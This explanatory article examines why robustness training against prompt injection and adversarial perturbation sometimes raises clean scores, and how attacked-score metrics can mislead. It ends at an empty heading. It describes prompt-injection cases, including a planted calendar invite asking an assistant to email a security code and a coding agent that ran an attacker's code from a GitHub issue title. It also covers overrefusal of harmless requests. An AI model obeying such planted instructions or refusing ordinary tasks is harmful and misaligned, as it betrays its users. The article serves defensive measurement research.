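# When robustness training improves capability, and what that says about safety metrics

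## What robustness training is and why a rising score needs explaining

Robustness training is any training meant to keep a model's behaviour correct under attack or in hazardous conditions. Researchers developed early versions for image classifiers, which can misclassify a picture after small changes to it. Much of the current work concerns agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a bank account and read text written by strangers as they work.

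The training usually has a drawback, since a wary agent may do its ordinary work a little worse. Researchers call this loss the safety tax, or the alignment tax in Türkoğlu's *Large Language Models* (2026). Sometimes, though, ordinary performance improves. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent against an attacker that planted instructions in web pages. The agent's task completion rate rose from 48.07% to 57.48% with the attacker present, as intended, but it also rose from 74.89% to 81.33% with no attacker present.

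An improvement in ordinary capability makes an improvement in robustness harder to interpret. An agent that has simply become better at filling in web forms will also fill in more of them under attack, so anyone looking only at its score under attack would credit the defence with gains that came from practice.

### What a benchmark measures and what training changes

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the right one. The score is evidence about reasoning only to the extent that the task and metric capture it. To get a problem marked correct, the model also has to follow the instructions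 and put its answer where the grader will find it. Of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in the paper, 21.1% require a particular output format. A model could therefore score higher on a maths benchmark only because it got better at following instructions.

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). At that stage it contains a lot of knowledge but is not very useful. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and may respond with a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model behave as intended. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three methods.

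Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on expert demonstrations by raising the probability it assigns to each token of the expert's answer. This teaches form very well, but a model that only imitates cannot surpass its demonstrator.

In preference training, a judge compares two answers, and the update makes the better one more likely and the other less likely. The training works on whole responses rather than single tokens. Lambert thinks it mainly changes the model's style, with a smaller gain in capabilities.

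Reinforcement learning uses no example answers. The model makes its own attempts at a task, a program or a judging model scores them, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that task. The method also depends on accurate scoring. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

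All of these methods adjust the same weights the model uses for everything else. When an agent is rewarded for finishing a hotel booking despite a planted instruction, it gets practice at both resisting such instructions and booking hotels.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training is robustness training on inputs built to make the current model fail. Developers attack the model, train it on the attacks that worked, then repeat the process on the updated model.

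*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a robustness training method for language models. It starts with an ordinary request and an accompanying document. An attacking model proposes eight instructions to hide in the document, the model under training answers all eight versions, and a judging model scores from 1 to 10 how far each answer went towards the attacker's goal. The attacking model sees the scores and comments and tries again. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the strongest hidden instruction goes into a training example, and the update teaches the model to prefer the answer to the real request over the answer that the hidden instruction asked for. The next batch of attacks is run against the updated model.

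The looped training takes 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs for a model of 8 billion parameters, but training on a fixed set of attacks can leave a model vulnerable to attackers that search for weaknesses. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence, used a fixed set. In Chen and colleagues' tests on the 8-billion-parameter model, template attacks succeeded only 1.8% of the time against it, but an attacker that searched for weaknesses, with up to 800 tries per case, succeeded 89.1% of the time. The looped training, together with a change to the training objective, reduced that to 12.3%.

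The training barely changed ordinary performance. Chen and colleagues also trained a larger model on the injections saved from the first run, and none of its eight scores on attack-free tasks changed by more than 2.3 points. The training method gives some reason to expect this. The "right" answer in each example is whatever the undefended model would have written with no injection present, so the examples contain no better way of doing the ordinary task. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks, as in *AdvSim2Real*, does not have this limit.

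### The scores, on one office assistant

An agent's clean score is the share of tasks it completes when no attack is present. Papers on agents often call it benign utility. For example, an assistant with access to a worker's mail and calendar might be asked, "How many appointments do I have today?" It completes the task if it gives the right number.

Now suppose a stranger sends a meeting invitation whose description tells the assistant to email a security code from the inbox to an outside address before doing anything else. This is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction planted in a web page, file or tool result to divert an agent from its user's task. The assistant receives the text through its own calendar tool, without any direct contact with the attacker. It can't protect itself by ignoring the calendar, because it needs the calendar to answer the user's question. Hashmi and colleagues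 make the same point about web pages. Chen and colleagues cite an incident in which a coding agent read the title of an issue on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and ran an attacker's code as a result.

Two scores describe what happens next. The attacked score (also called utility under attack) is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes correctly while an attack is present, which here means reporting the right number of appointments. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker gets what they wanted, which here means the assistant sends the code. The two need not add up to 100%, because a confused assistant might miscount the appointments and send nothing, which lowers the attacked score without changing the ASR.

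Overrefusal means refusing or abandoning harmless requests. The assistant might decline to open the calendar, or stop with a security warning because a colleague's entry reads "please bring the slides". Such an assistant scores very well if ASR is the only measure.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark that made these scores standard. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated domains: 40 in an office workspace, 21 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. Pairing these with attackers' goals gives 629 attacked cases, and the version that Chen and colleagues ran has 949. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how the injections are placed where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as in an email body or a file. A program grades each run by checking the agent's output and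 the state of the mailbox, calendar or account afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the grader, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the grader.

### How a better agent can pass for a safer one

Divide the attacked score by the clean score and the result is retention, the fraction of its ordinary performance that the agent keeps under attack. Turned round:

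attacked score = clean score × retention

An agent's attacked score is, by definition, its clean score multiplied by its retention, so it can rise even when the agent is no better at resisting attacks. This is easy to forget when reading a results table. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks when nobody interferes and has a retention of 70%. Its attacked score is 0.60 × 0.70, or 42%. Further training that improves its office work but not its resistance might raise the clean score to 75% and leave retention at 70%. The attacked score would then rise by 10.5 percentage points to 52.5%, though the agent would be as easy to divert as before.

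AgentDojo reports a real case of the same arithmetic, with no training involved. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence that repeats the user's request after every tool call. It raised the clean score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from about 69% to 85.5%, and its attacked score from 50.0% to 67.3%. Retention rose from roughly 72% to 79%, so the defence did make the model harder to divert. But if retention had not changed, the attacked score would still have reached 62%, so about 12 of the 17 points came from the better clean score.

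Retention can mislead in its own ways, and AgentDojo's original results for undefended models show one of them. The results are too old to serve as a current ranking, but they illustrate the problem well.

| Model (2024) | Clean score | Attacked score | ASR | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% | 73% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% | 79% |
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% | 99% |

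Command-R+ has the highest retention and the lowest attack success rate, but it fails three tasks out of four. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often cannot carry out the attacker's instruction even when they fall for it. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus have nearly the same attacked score but very different attack success rates. Retention can also rise because the clean score fell. If an agent drops from 75% to 60% on clean tasks while its attacked score stays at 52.5%, its retention climbs from 70% to 87.5% with no improvement under attack. Even a constant ratio doesn't quite prove constant resistance, since the tasks an agent has newly learned may be easier or harder to attack than the old ones.

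Still, *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tested 19 models in 41,824 attacked runs, found that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust. In the AgentDojo results, the more capable models tended to be easier to hijack. So when retention rises after training, an ordinary gain in capability is not an obvious explanation.

### Three explanations and a null hypothesis

Why would the clean score rise at all when the aim of the training was safety?

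One possibility is that the model learned instruction tracking, which means keeping to the authorised instruction when other text in the context competes with it. An attack is an extreme case of competing text. Long documents, earlier tool results and half-relevant emails are milder cases, and they can make an agent lose track of its instruction even without an attacker. Training against the extreme case might help with the mild ones. The repeated-request defence offers some support for this. Debenedetti and colleagues were surprised to find that several of their defences raised the clean score, "presumably because they put more emphasis on the original instructions", but they did not test this explanation.

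The rise may instead be a gain in general capability that someone reports as a gain in safety. More training may have made the agent better at tasks in general, raising its clean score. The attacked score would then rise too, because it is the clean score multiplied by the fraction of performance that survives attack. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title word for presenting capability improvements as safety advances. This can happen without dishonesty if someone publishes the attacked score without dividing it by the clean score.

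Benchmark overlap is a less flattering explanation for a rising score. If the training tasks resemble the benchmark in subject, format or environment, the score rises without an equal gain elsewhere. For example, an agent trained on simulated calendars will do well on a test that uses them. The attacks in training and testing can also overlap, which inflates retention. Meta-SecAlign, for instance, looked nearly invulnerable to template attacks like those in its training.

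The first explanation to consider is the null hypothesis, that the training had no effect and the score moved by chance. On AgentDojo, one task out of 97 is worth about one point, so the difference between Chen and colleagues' defended model (90.7%) and the undefended one (89.7%) is a single task. In the same table, Meta-SecAlign gained five points on AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, and lost about two on AgentDojo. The gain is three tasks out of 60 and the loss is two out of 97, and both are too small to support a theory.

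The published margins can also be too narrow. Debenedetti and colleagues give GPT-4o's clean score a 95% margin of 3.6 points either way, which would be right for 629 independent cases. But those cases share only 97 different user tasks, and a sample of 97 gives a margin of about nine points. Comparing two models task by task, and counting the tasks on which they differ, is more precise than comparing their averages. Repeated runs measure variation only in the step that is repeated. Hashmi and colleagues report three evaluation runs of one trained agent, which doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out. Many papers report even less, and Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in just 16.0% of the benchmark papers they reviewed. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute,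 says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

Three kinds of evidence are relevant to the choice: scores on benchmarks unrelated to the training, comparison with a matched control, and results on attacks unlike those in the training. A matched control is a model given the same amount and kind of training, but without the part meant to improve safety. For adversarial training, the control would normally train on the same tasks for the same number of updates, with the injections removed.

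| | Unrelated benchmarks | Matched control | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tracking | Gains where the context is long or cluttered, little change on short questions | Control gains much less | Retention rises |
| Relabelled capability gain | Gains almost everywhere | Control gains about as much | Attacked score rises with the clean score, retention stays flat |
| Benchmark overlap | Little or no gain | Control gains as much if it trained on the same tasks, little if it trained on different ones | Retention stays flat, and any earlier rise on familiar attacks disappears |
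| Noise | Small moves in both directions | Difference no larger than between two runs of one recipe | No consistent change |

The matched control is the most important check here and the easiest to leave out. In *AdvSim2Real*, the agent's first stage of training included no attacks, yet that stage alone raised its score under attack. Comparing the finished agent only with the untrained one would credit the attack training with the gains from both stages. A control trained on the same tasks can't be used to separate a capability gain from benchmark overlap, because its score would reflect both. Separating them requires the unrelated benchmarks or another control trained on different tasks.

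Gains on unrelated benchmarks are also ambiguous evidence. If most tests partly measure instruction-following, as Bean and colleagues argue, then better instruction tracking could raise scores on tests that have nothing to do with attacks. This would look like a general capability gain, and perhaps it would be one. An agent that keeps track of its user's request through a long and messy job is more capable by most people's standards, and also safer. Ren and colleagues ask whether a technique improves safety disproportionately, compared with everything else the model does. By that test, instruction tracking counts as safety progress only to the extent that resistance to attacks improves by more than the general gain would account for.

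More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Training on office tasks with planted instructions might teach an agent to stick to the request, make it better with calendars, and get it used to the benchmark's format. Explaining a real case therefore means estimating how much each effect contributed to the rise in score.

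## Image and text classifiers trained on perturbed inputs

Robustness training usually lowers an image classifier's clean score, which is the share of unaltered test pictures that it labels correctly. The classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a label such as "cat", and an attacker changes those numbers too slightly for a person to notice. The attacked score is the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one up to a fixed limit. Vision papers call the clean score standard (or natural) accuracy and the attacked score robust accuracy.

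Most of the main results date from 2017 to 2020 and come from networks that are long out of date. The results are still worth knowing because classifiers are simple enough that researchers can prove theorems about them and run controls that agent papers often omit.

### The loss of accuracy

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

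minimise over θ: E [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's weights. L is the loss, which rises as the network gives the correct label less probability. S is the set of alterations δ that the attacker may make, and E is the average over all pictures. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the allowed alteration that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum represents training, the search for weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

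Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack starts from a random alteration within that limit. At each step, it works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, moves the value two units in that direction, and pulls it back to the limit if it has gone past. After seven steps, the network trains on the altered picture with its correct label. The attack on the next pictures targets the updated network, as in the loop that Chen and colleagues use for language models.

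Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) report in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95.2% to 87.3%, but raised accuracy under attack from 0.8% to 45.8%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell much less, from 99.2% to 98.8%, and accuracy against the strongest attack was 89.3% after adversarial training.

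Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attacker, the networks gave every picture the same label, though ordinary training would have made them accurate. This is probably because a robust classifier has to correctly label each picture and all slightly altered versions of it, which requires a more complicated boundary between classes.

The loss of clean accuracy grows with the strength of the attack used in training. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against attackers with different perturbation limits. Accuracy on clean pictures was 92.2% with ordinary training, 89.6% with a limit of 2, 86.5% with a limit of 4 and 79.6% with a limit of 8. At the limit of 8, mixing clean pictures into each training batch raised clean accuracy by about five points but lowered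 accuracy under attack from 41.9% to 37.6%.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 models trained without adversarial training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The more accurate models were generally easier to fool. One fitted curve implies that the alteration needed to fool a model shrinks by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The models also differ in design, so this comparison can't show that accuracy itself caused the weakness.

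### A task on which no classifier can have both

Better training methods might remove the loss. Tsipras and colleagues argued that it may be unavoidable whatever the training method, and constructed an artificial task to prove that this can happen.

In this task every input belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, with equal probability. The input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
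- Each weak feature is a random draw from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each weak feature points to the right class only about 51% of the time. Averaging them cancels most of the noise. The average has a mean of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it points to the right class about 99.9% of the time. To score high on clean inputs, a classifier should therefore use the average of the weak features, even if the strong feature is right 95% of the time.

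An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06, or 2η, cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1. But the attacker can make each weak feature lean 0.03 towards the wrong class instead of 0.03 towards the right one. The accuracy of the weak features' average then falls from 99.9% to 0.1%.

The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If the clean score is at least 1 − δ, then the attacked score is at most

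pδ / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.19, so a classifier that is right on 99% of clean inputs can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones.

The reason is easiest to see by counting. Take 10,000 clean inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 500 of them, and there the classifier has to side with the weak features to be right. A 99% clean score allows it 100 mistakes, so it can side with the strong feature on at most 100 of those 500 inputs, or one in five. Under attack, the 9,500 inputs with a correct strong feature look exactly like those 500 awkward cases, since the strong feature points one way and the weak ones point the other. This time the strong feature is right. But the classifier can't tell the two situations apart, so it sides with the strong feature only one time in five, and gets 1,900 of the 9,500 right. That is 19% of the total. (On the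 other 500 inputs, the attack leaves every feature pointing the wrong way.)

A classifier that ignores the weak features scores 95% with or without an attacker. Adversarial training produces this solution for the simple linear classifiers that Tsipras and colleagues analysed. The clean score falls by about five points because the classifier no longer uses information that was useful but easy to manipulate. More data or a better algorithm would not remove this conflict between clean accuracy and robustness, because it comes from the task.

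### Dividing the error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the errors a classifier makes under attack into two kinds:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The robust error is 100% minus the attacked score, and the natural error is 100% minus the clean score. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an allowed alteration can push across the boundary between classes. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5% (87.3 minus 45.8). For the ordinary network, the figures are 4.8% and 94.4%. Adversarial training therefore raised the natural error by about 8 points and lowered the boundary error by about 53.

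This expresses the same information as retention, but as a subtraction. The ordinary network's retention is below 1%, and the adversarially trained network's is 52%. Unlike in many of the agent results, a gain in ordinary skill can't explain the improvement here, because the clean score went down.

Zhang and colleagues turned the equation into a training method called TRADES. Its loss has one term that penalizes wrong labels on clean pictures and another that penalizes different outputs for a picture and its altered copy. When they raised the weight on the second term from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

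The equation allows both errors to fall together, so it doesn't itself imply a trade-off. To show that they can conflict, Zhang and colleagues used another artificial task. They divided a line into strips exactly as wide as the attacker's limit and assigned the strips alternately to two classes. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can move any point into a strip of the other class. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

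### Whether the conflict is real for photographs

In both artificial tasks, the classes are close enough together for an attacker to move an input from one to the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is also true of real pictures. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the closest test and training pictures from different classes were 0.220 apart, about seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. The smallest gap was in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the closest training pictures from different classes were 0.094 apart after the researchers removed three bad examples, with the same attack limit of 0.031.

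If pictures from different classes are always at least 2r apart and an attacker can move a picture by at most r, then a perfect and robust classifier exists. It labels each picture with the class that has the nearest member. A cat picture starts at least 2r from every other class, so after the attack it is at most r from its original and at least r from every other class. The nearest class is still "cat" unless the picture lands exactly halfway between the cats and another class.

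This is a strong reply to the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable on these benchmarks, but it doesn't provide a way to train the classifier. Applying the nearest-member rule requires having every picture that could belong to each class. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their measurements come from finite collections, and a larger collection could contain closer pairs. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They wrote that even if a perfect and robust classifier exists, current networks may get their accuracy from easily manipulated features, and would lose some of it when robust training removes those features.

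Yang and colleagues investigated whether networks struggle to be both accurate and robust because they generalise poorly from training pictures to new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was right on 99.8% of clean training pictures but only 83.5% of clean test pictures. Under attack, those scores fell to about 93% and 43.5%, a much wider gap. The network could therefore be both accurate and robust on pictures it had trained on. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and is a standard way to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, dropout raised a TRADES network's clean score from 91.9% to 94.1% and its score under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout still had a higher clean score, at 96.7%.

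Raghunathan and colleagues explained how robust training could hurt even when every altered example has the right label and a perfect solution exists. In a small version of their example, a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of two inputs, a and b. The true answer is always a, so the right weights are 1 and 0. At first the training data contain no information about either weight, so the fitting procedure, which chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, sets both to 0. Adding a correct example with a = 1, b = 1 and answer 1 changes the weights to ½ and ½. The weight on a has improved, but the weight on b, which was right before, is now wrong. If b has more than three times the variance of a in the test data, the model's total error goes up.

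The harm comes from having too few examples to settle both weights, so more data should reduce it. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-score gap between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they added labelled pictures. Labels are expensive, so they also tested robust self-training, which trains an ordinary classifier, uses it to label many unlabelled pictures, and then does adversarial training on both sets.

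| Training on CIFAR-10 | Extra unlabelled pictures | Clean score | Attacked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Robust self-training improved both scores compared with plain adversarial training. It reached 91.8%, which is 4.6 points below an ordinary classifier trained with the same extra pictures (96.4%). Comparing it with an ordinary classifier trained without them (95.2%) would understate the loss as 3.4 points, because the extra pictures help ordinary training too. When neither classifier had extra pictures, the loss was 7.9 points, so the additional data removed a little over 40% of it.

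The replies make a good case that the trade-off on these benchmarks comes from limited data and imperfect methods. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues holds for the task it describes, but nobody has shown that photographs have the same structure at the usual attack limits. In robustness training generally, a loss of capability that depends on data and method can become a gain when they change.

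### When the clean score rises

The earliest gains appeared when data were scarce. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes and found that with few examples, adversarial training improved accuracy on unperturbed inputs, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added examples, and with the full training set, adversarial training reduced that accuracy on the harder datasets. On the full MNIST set, one mild form of adversarial training scored 99.41%, against 99.31% for ordinary training. That is a difference of ten digits in a test set of 10,000, which could easily be chance.

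This seems to contradict Raghunathan and colleagues, who found that adversarial training hurts most when data are scarce. The datasets and attack strengths differ, which may be enough to explain the difference in results. Raghunathan and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which, for weak attacks, the gap between the two kinds of training first widens with more data and then closes. The two sets of results could fall on different parts of such a curve, though neither set of experiments was designed to test this.

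#### AdvProp

For large datasets, the best-known gain came from Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They wanted higher accuracy on clean pictures and used attacks only to create training data. They started from the premise that clean and altered pictures have different statistics inside a network. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal using its average and spread across the current batch. If a batch mixes clean and altered pictures, the average and spread fit neither kind.

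The AdvProp training method gives the network a second set of normalisation layers. Each training step takes a batch of clean pictures and creates altered copies by attacking the network through the second set. The clean pictures then pass through the main normalisation layers and the altered ones through the second set, with all other weights shared. The update reduces the sum of the two losses. The second set is discarded after training, so the finished network is no larger than an ordinary one.

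On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the clean score of EfficientNet-B7, a large network of the time, from 84.5% to 85.2%. The gain was at most 0.4 points for the smaller networks in the same family. On ResNets, an older family, the separate layers decided whether altered pictures helped or hurt:

| Change in clean score on ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
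| Clean and altered pictures, shared normalisation | −3.2 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| AdvProp | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The separate normalisation layers explain only part of the gain. With shared normalisation, EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.1%, only 0.1 points below its score with AdvProp. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because a large network can handle clean and altered images together, and because their attacks were weaker than those in earlier work, with a perturbation limit of 4 instead of 16. When they trained the smaller EfficientNet-B3 on altered images alone, its accuracy on clean images fell from 81.7% to 78.2%.

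AdvProp also improved results on unusual pictures. EfficientNet-B7's score rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and from 21.8% to 26.6% on pictures with their textures replaced. Its error measure on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged pictures fell from 59.4 to 52.9. These tests measure robustness in a broad sense, without an attacker who adapts to the network, and scores on them also depend on general skill. With ordinary training, the ImageNet-A score rises from 6.7% for the smallest EfficientNet to 37.7% for B7. Ren and colleagues have examined how vision robustness scores correlate with ImageNet accuracy.

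The comparison with ordinary training uses the same pictures but not the same computing time, because every attack step requires another pass through the network. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) includes a version of AdvProp cut to the ordinary training budget, which made only 15 passes through the data and reached 66.8% accuracy, far below full AdvProp. The gain therefore depended on a larger budget, at least for the original method. A stricter control would give ordinary training the same extra computing time.

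#### Transfer to other datasets

A robust network can also perform worse on the dataset it was trained on but better on others. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted ordinary and robust networks trained on ImageNet to 12 other image datasets. They used two methods. In one, they froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on the features from its last hidden layer. In the other, they continued training the whole network on the new dataset.

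With the network frozen, the robust models had higher average scores on all 12 datasets, with an average gain of about five points. The largest gains were on CIFAR-10 (81.3% to 95.5%) and CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes (60.1% to 81.2%). With the whole network retrained, the average gain was about three quarters of a point, and the robust models scored very slightly lower on two datasets. For one network design, strong adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after retraining from 96.1% to 97.3%.

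The comparison somewhat favours the robust models, because Salman and colleagues trained them at many levels of robustness and chose the best level for each new dataset. An ordinary model has only one level, zero. However, they used separate random seeds for choosing the level and for measuring the result, which guards against picking a lucky run.

The best level of robustness varied widely between datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 favoured strong robustness, while most of the others favoured levels about ten times lower. Salman and colleagues suspected that resolution was the cause. CIFAR pictures are tiny and have no fine detail when enlarged to ImageNet size, so a network that ignores fine detail loses nothing. When they shrank the other datasets to CIFAR size and enlarged them again, the datasets' curves became much more alike. They still consider it an open problem why transfer improves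 in general.

The robust models did worse on the benchmark closest to their training and better on the others, so benchmark overlap can't explain these gains. A researcher would have reported that robustness training reduced capability if they had tested only on ImageNet, and that it improved capability if they had tested only on CIFAR-10.

#### FreeLB

Text is harder to perturb than images because a word can't be changed slightly, as a shade of grey can. But language models turn each word into a list of numbers before processing it, and a trainer can alter those numbers. *FreeLB* (2019) uses this form of adversarial training while adapting a language model to a particular task.

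GLUE is a collection of language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. FreeLB raised the overall GLUE score of BERT-base, a small language model of the time, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of the larger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, RoBERTa scored 78.81% with FreeLB, 1.25 points more than in the comparison run without it. But a separately published RoBERTa result was already 78.43%, less than 0.4 points below the FreeLB score. Gains this small can depend on how carefully researchers tuned the baseline.

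These gains are also weak evidence of resistance to real attacks. GLUE doesn't test models against attacks, and someone who sends a hostile message can choose its words but can't change the numbers inside the model.

### How perturbation acts as regularisation

None of the three explanations for a rising clean score fits these cases well. A classifier has one fixed task, so it has no competing instructions to track. Benchmark overlap is also a poor explanation, since the ordinary network trains on the same pictures and is evaluated on the same test. A general gain in capability did occur in some cases, but that describes the result without explaining why altered pictures produced it.

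The most plausible cause is regularisation, which means any change to training that stops a model from fitting accidental details of its training examples. A large network can often label its whole training set correctly in many ways, some of which rely on coincidences, such as a faint pattern of pixels that happens to appear in most of the training pictures of frogs but doesn't help identify frogs in new pictures. If an attacker can erase or reverse the pattern with a small alteration, the network has to find other evidence, which is more likely to hold for new frogs.

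Adversarial training can also be described as a form of data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by changing existing ones without changing their labels. Developers routinely do this by flipping, cropping and rotating pictures. Adversarial training selects the changes that most increase the network's current error. Tsipras and colleagues discuss the view that this makes it the "ultimate" form of augmentation, and their small-data results partly support that view.

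The same process can also cause the losses. Small alterations remove accidental patterns, but they also remove faint patterns that are real and useful, like the weak features in the artificial task. When data are scarce, accidental patterns are a serious problem, and removing them can help more than losing the useful ones hurts. With more data, ordinary training already separates real patterns from accidental ones. Gains are also more likely with gentle attacks and large networks, as AdvProp found, because gentle attacks remove less of the useful information and large networks have room to learn both original and altered pictures.

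If regularisation is the cause, other kinds of augmentation should produce similar gains, and there is some evidence that they do. Xie and colleagues compared AdvProp with AutoAugment, which applies an automatically chosen mixture of ordinary image changes. Over a baseline with only basic image preprocessing, AutoAugment improved EfficientNet-B7 by 0.5 points, AdvProp by 0.9 and the two together by 1.2. The combined gain is smaller than the sum, which suggests that their effects partly overlap. For the smallest network, AutoAugment was slightly better than AdvProp.

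Raghunathan and colleagues make a more direct comparison using rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 pictures. Ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 94.6%. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised it to 95.0%, and training on a single random one raised it to 95.1%, so choosing the worst case added nothing to clean accuracy. It did raise accuracy under attack, which was 73.9% with the worst case and 67.7% with random changes. The clean gains are only 40 or 50 pictures out of 10,000, which is near the limit of what the test can detect. But the pattern is what would be expected from regularisation, with varied training pictures improving clean accuracy whether or not they are chosen adversarially.

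This complicates the use of a matched control. Removing the attacks also removes the regularisation they provided, so the control would gain less than the robust model, which is also what instruction tracking predicts for an agent. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need another control that receives harmless variation instead of attacks. This could be random rotation for an image classifier, or web pages with irrelevant text that contains no instruction for an agent. If the clean score rises just as much with harmless variation, learning to resist the attacker was not the cause.

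### Large vision and vision-language models

Recent work still treats poorer generalisation as the normal result of adversarial training. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, trace part of this problem to features that are hard to learn from attacked examples, and find that guidance from a model trained on clean data can help. Robust self-training similarly uses an ordinary classifier to label the extra training images.

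CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, is trained on a huge number of pictures and captions from the web, and can label pictures in categories it wasn't explicitly trained on. LLaVA connects a vision model of this type to a language model so that it can answer questions about a picture. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that adversarial fine-tuning still trades clean performance for robustness in these newer models, and that the loss is severe with standard methods. Its proposed method, R-Adapt, greatly reduces the loss, and also works on LLaVA with little effect on clean performance. The paper aims to limit the loss and doesn't present robustness as a way to improve clean scores.

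Most of these methods add robustness to a model that has already finished its main training. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) instead introduces attacks during CLIP's pre-training and again when LLaVA learns to follow instructions. To limit computation, pre-training starts with small images and two-step attacks, then moves to larger images and attacks of three and four steps. In early experiments, adding a captioning task improved both clean and robust performance. That benefit came from a richer training task, so a comparison with an ordinary CLIP model would need to train that model on captioning too.

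The regularisation account may explain why the gains of 2019 have not become routine. A model trained on a large share of the web's images has fewer accidental patterns to unlearn, and fine-tuning it on a much smaller set of attacked images can damage its general knowledge. If so, robustness training should be most likely to raise clean scores when a model has had little practice and few training examples. That describes many of the web and tool-using agents of the past two years better than it describes CLIP.

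## Chat models trained on human preferences and on refusals

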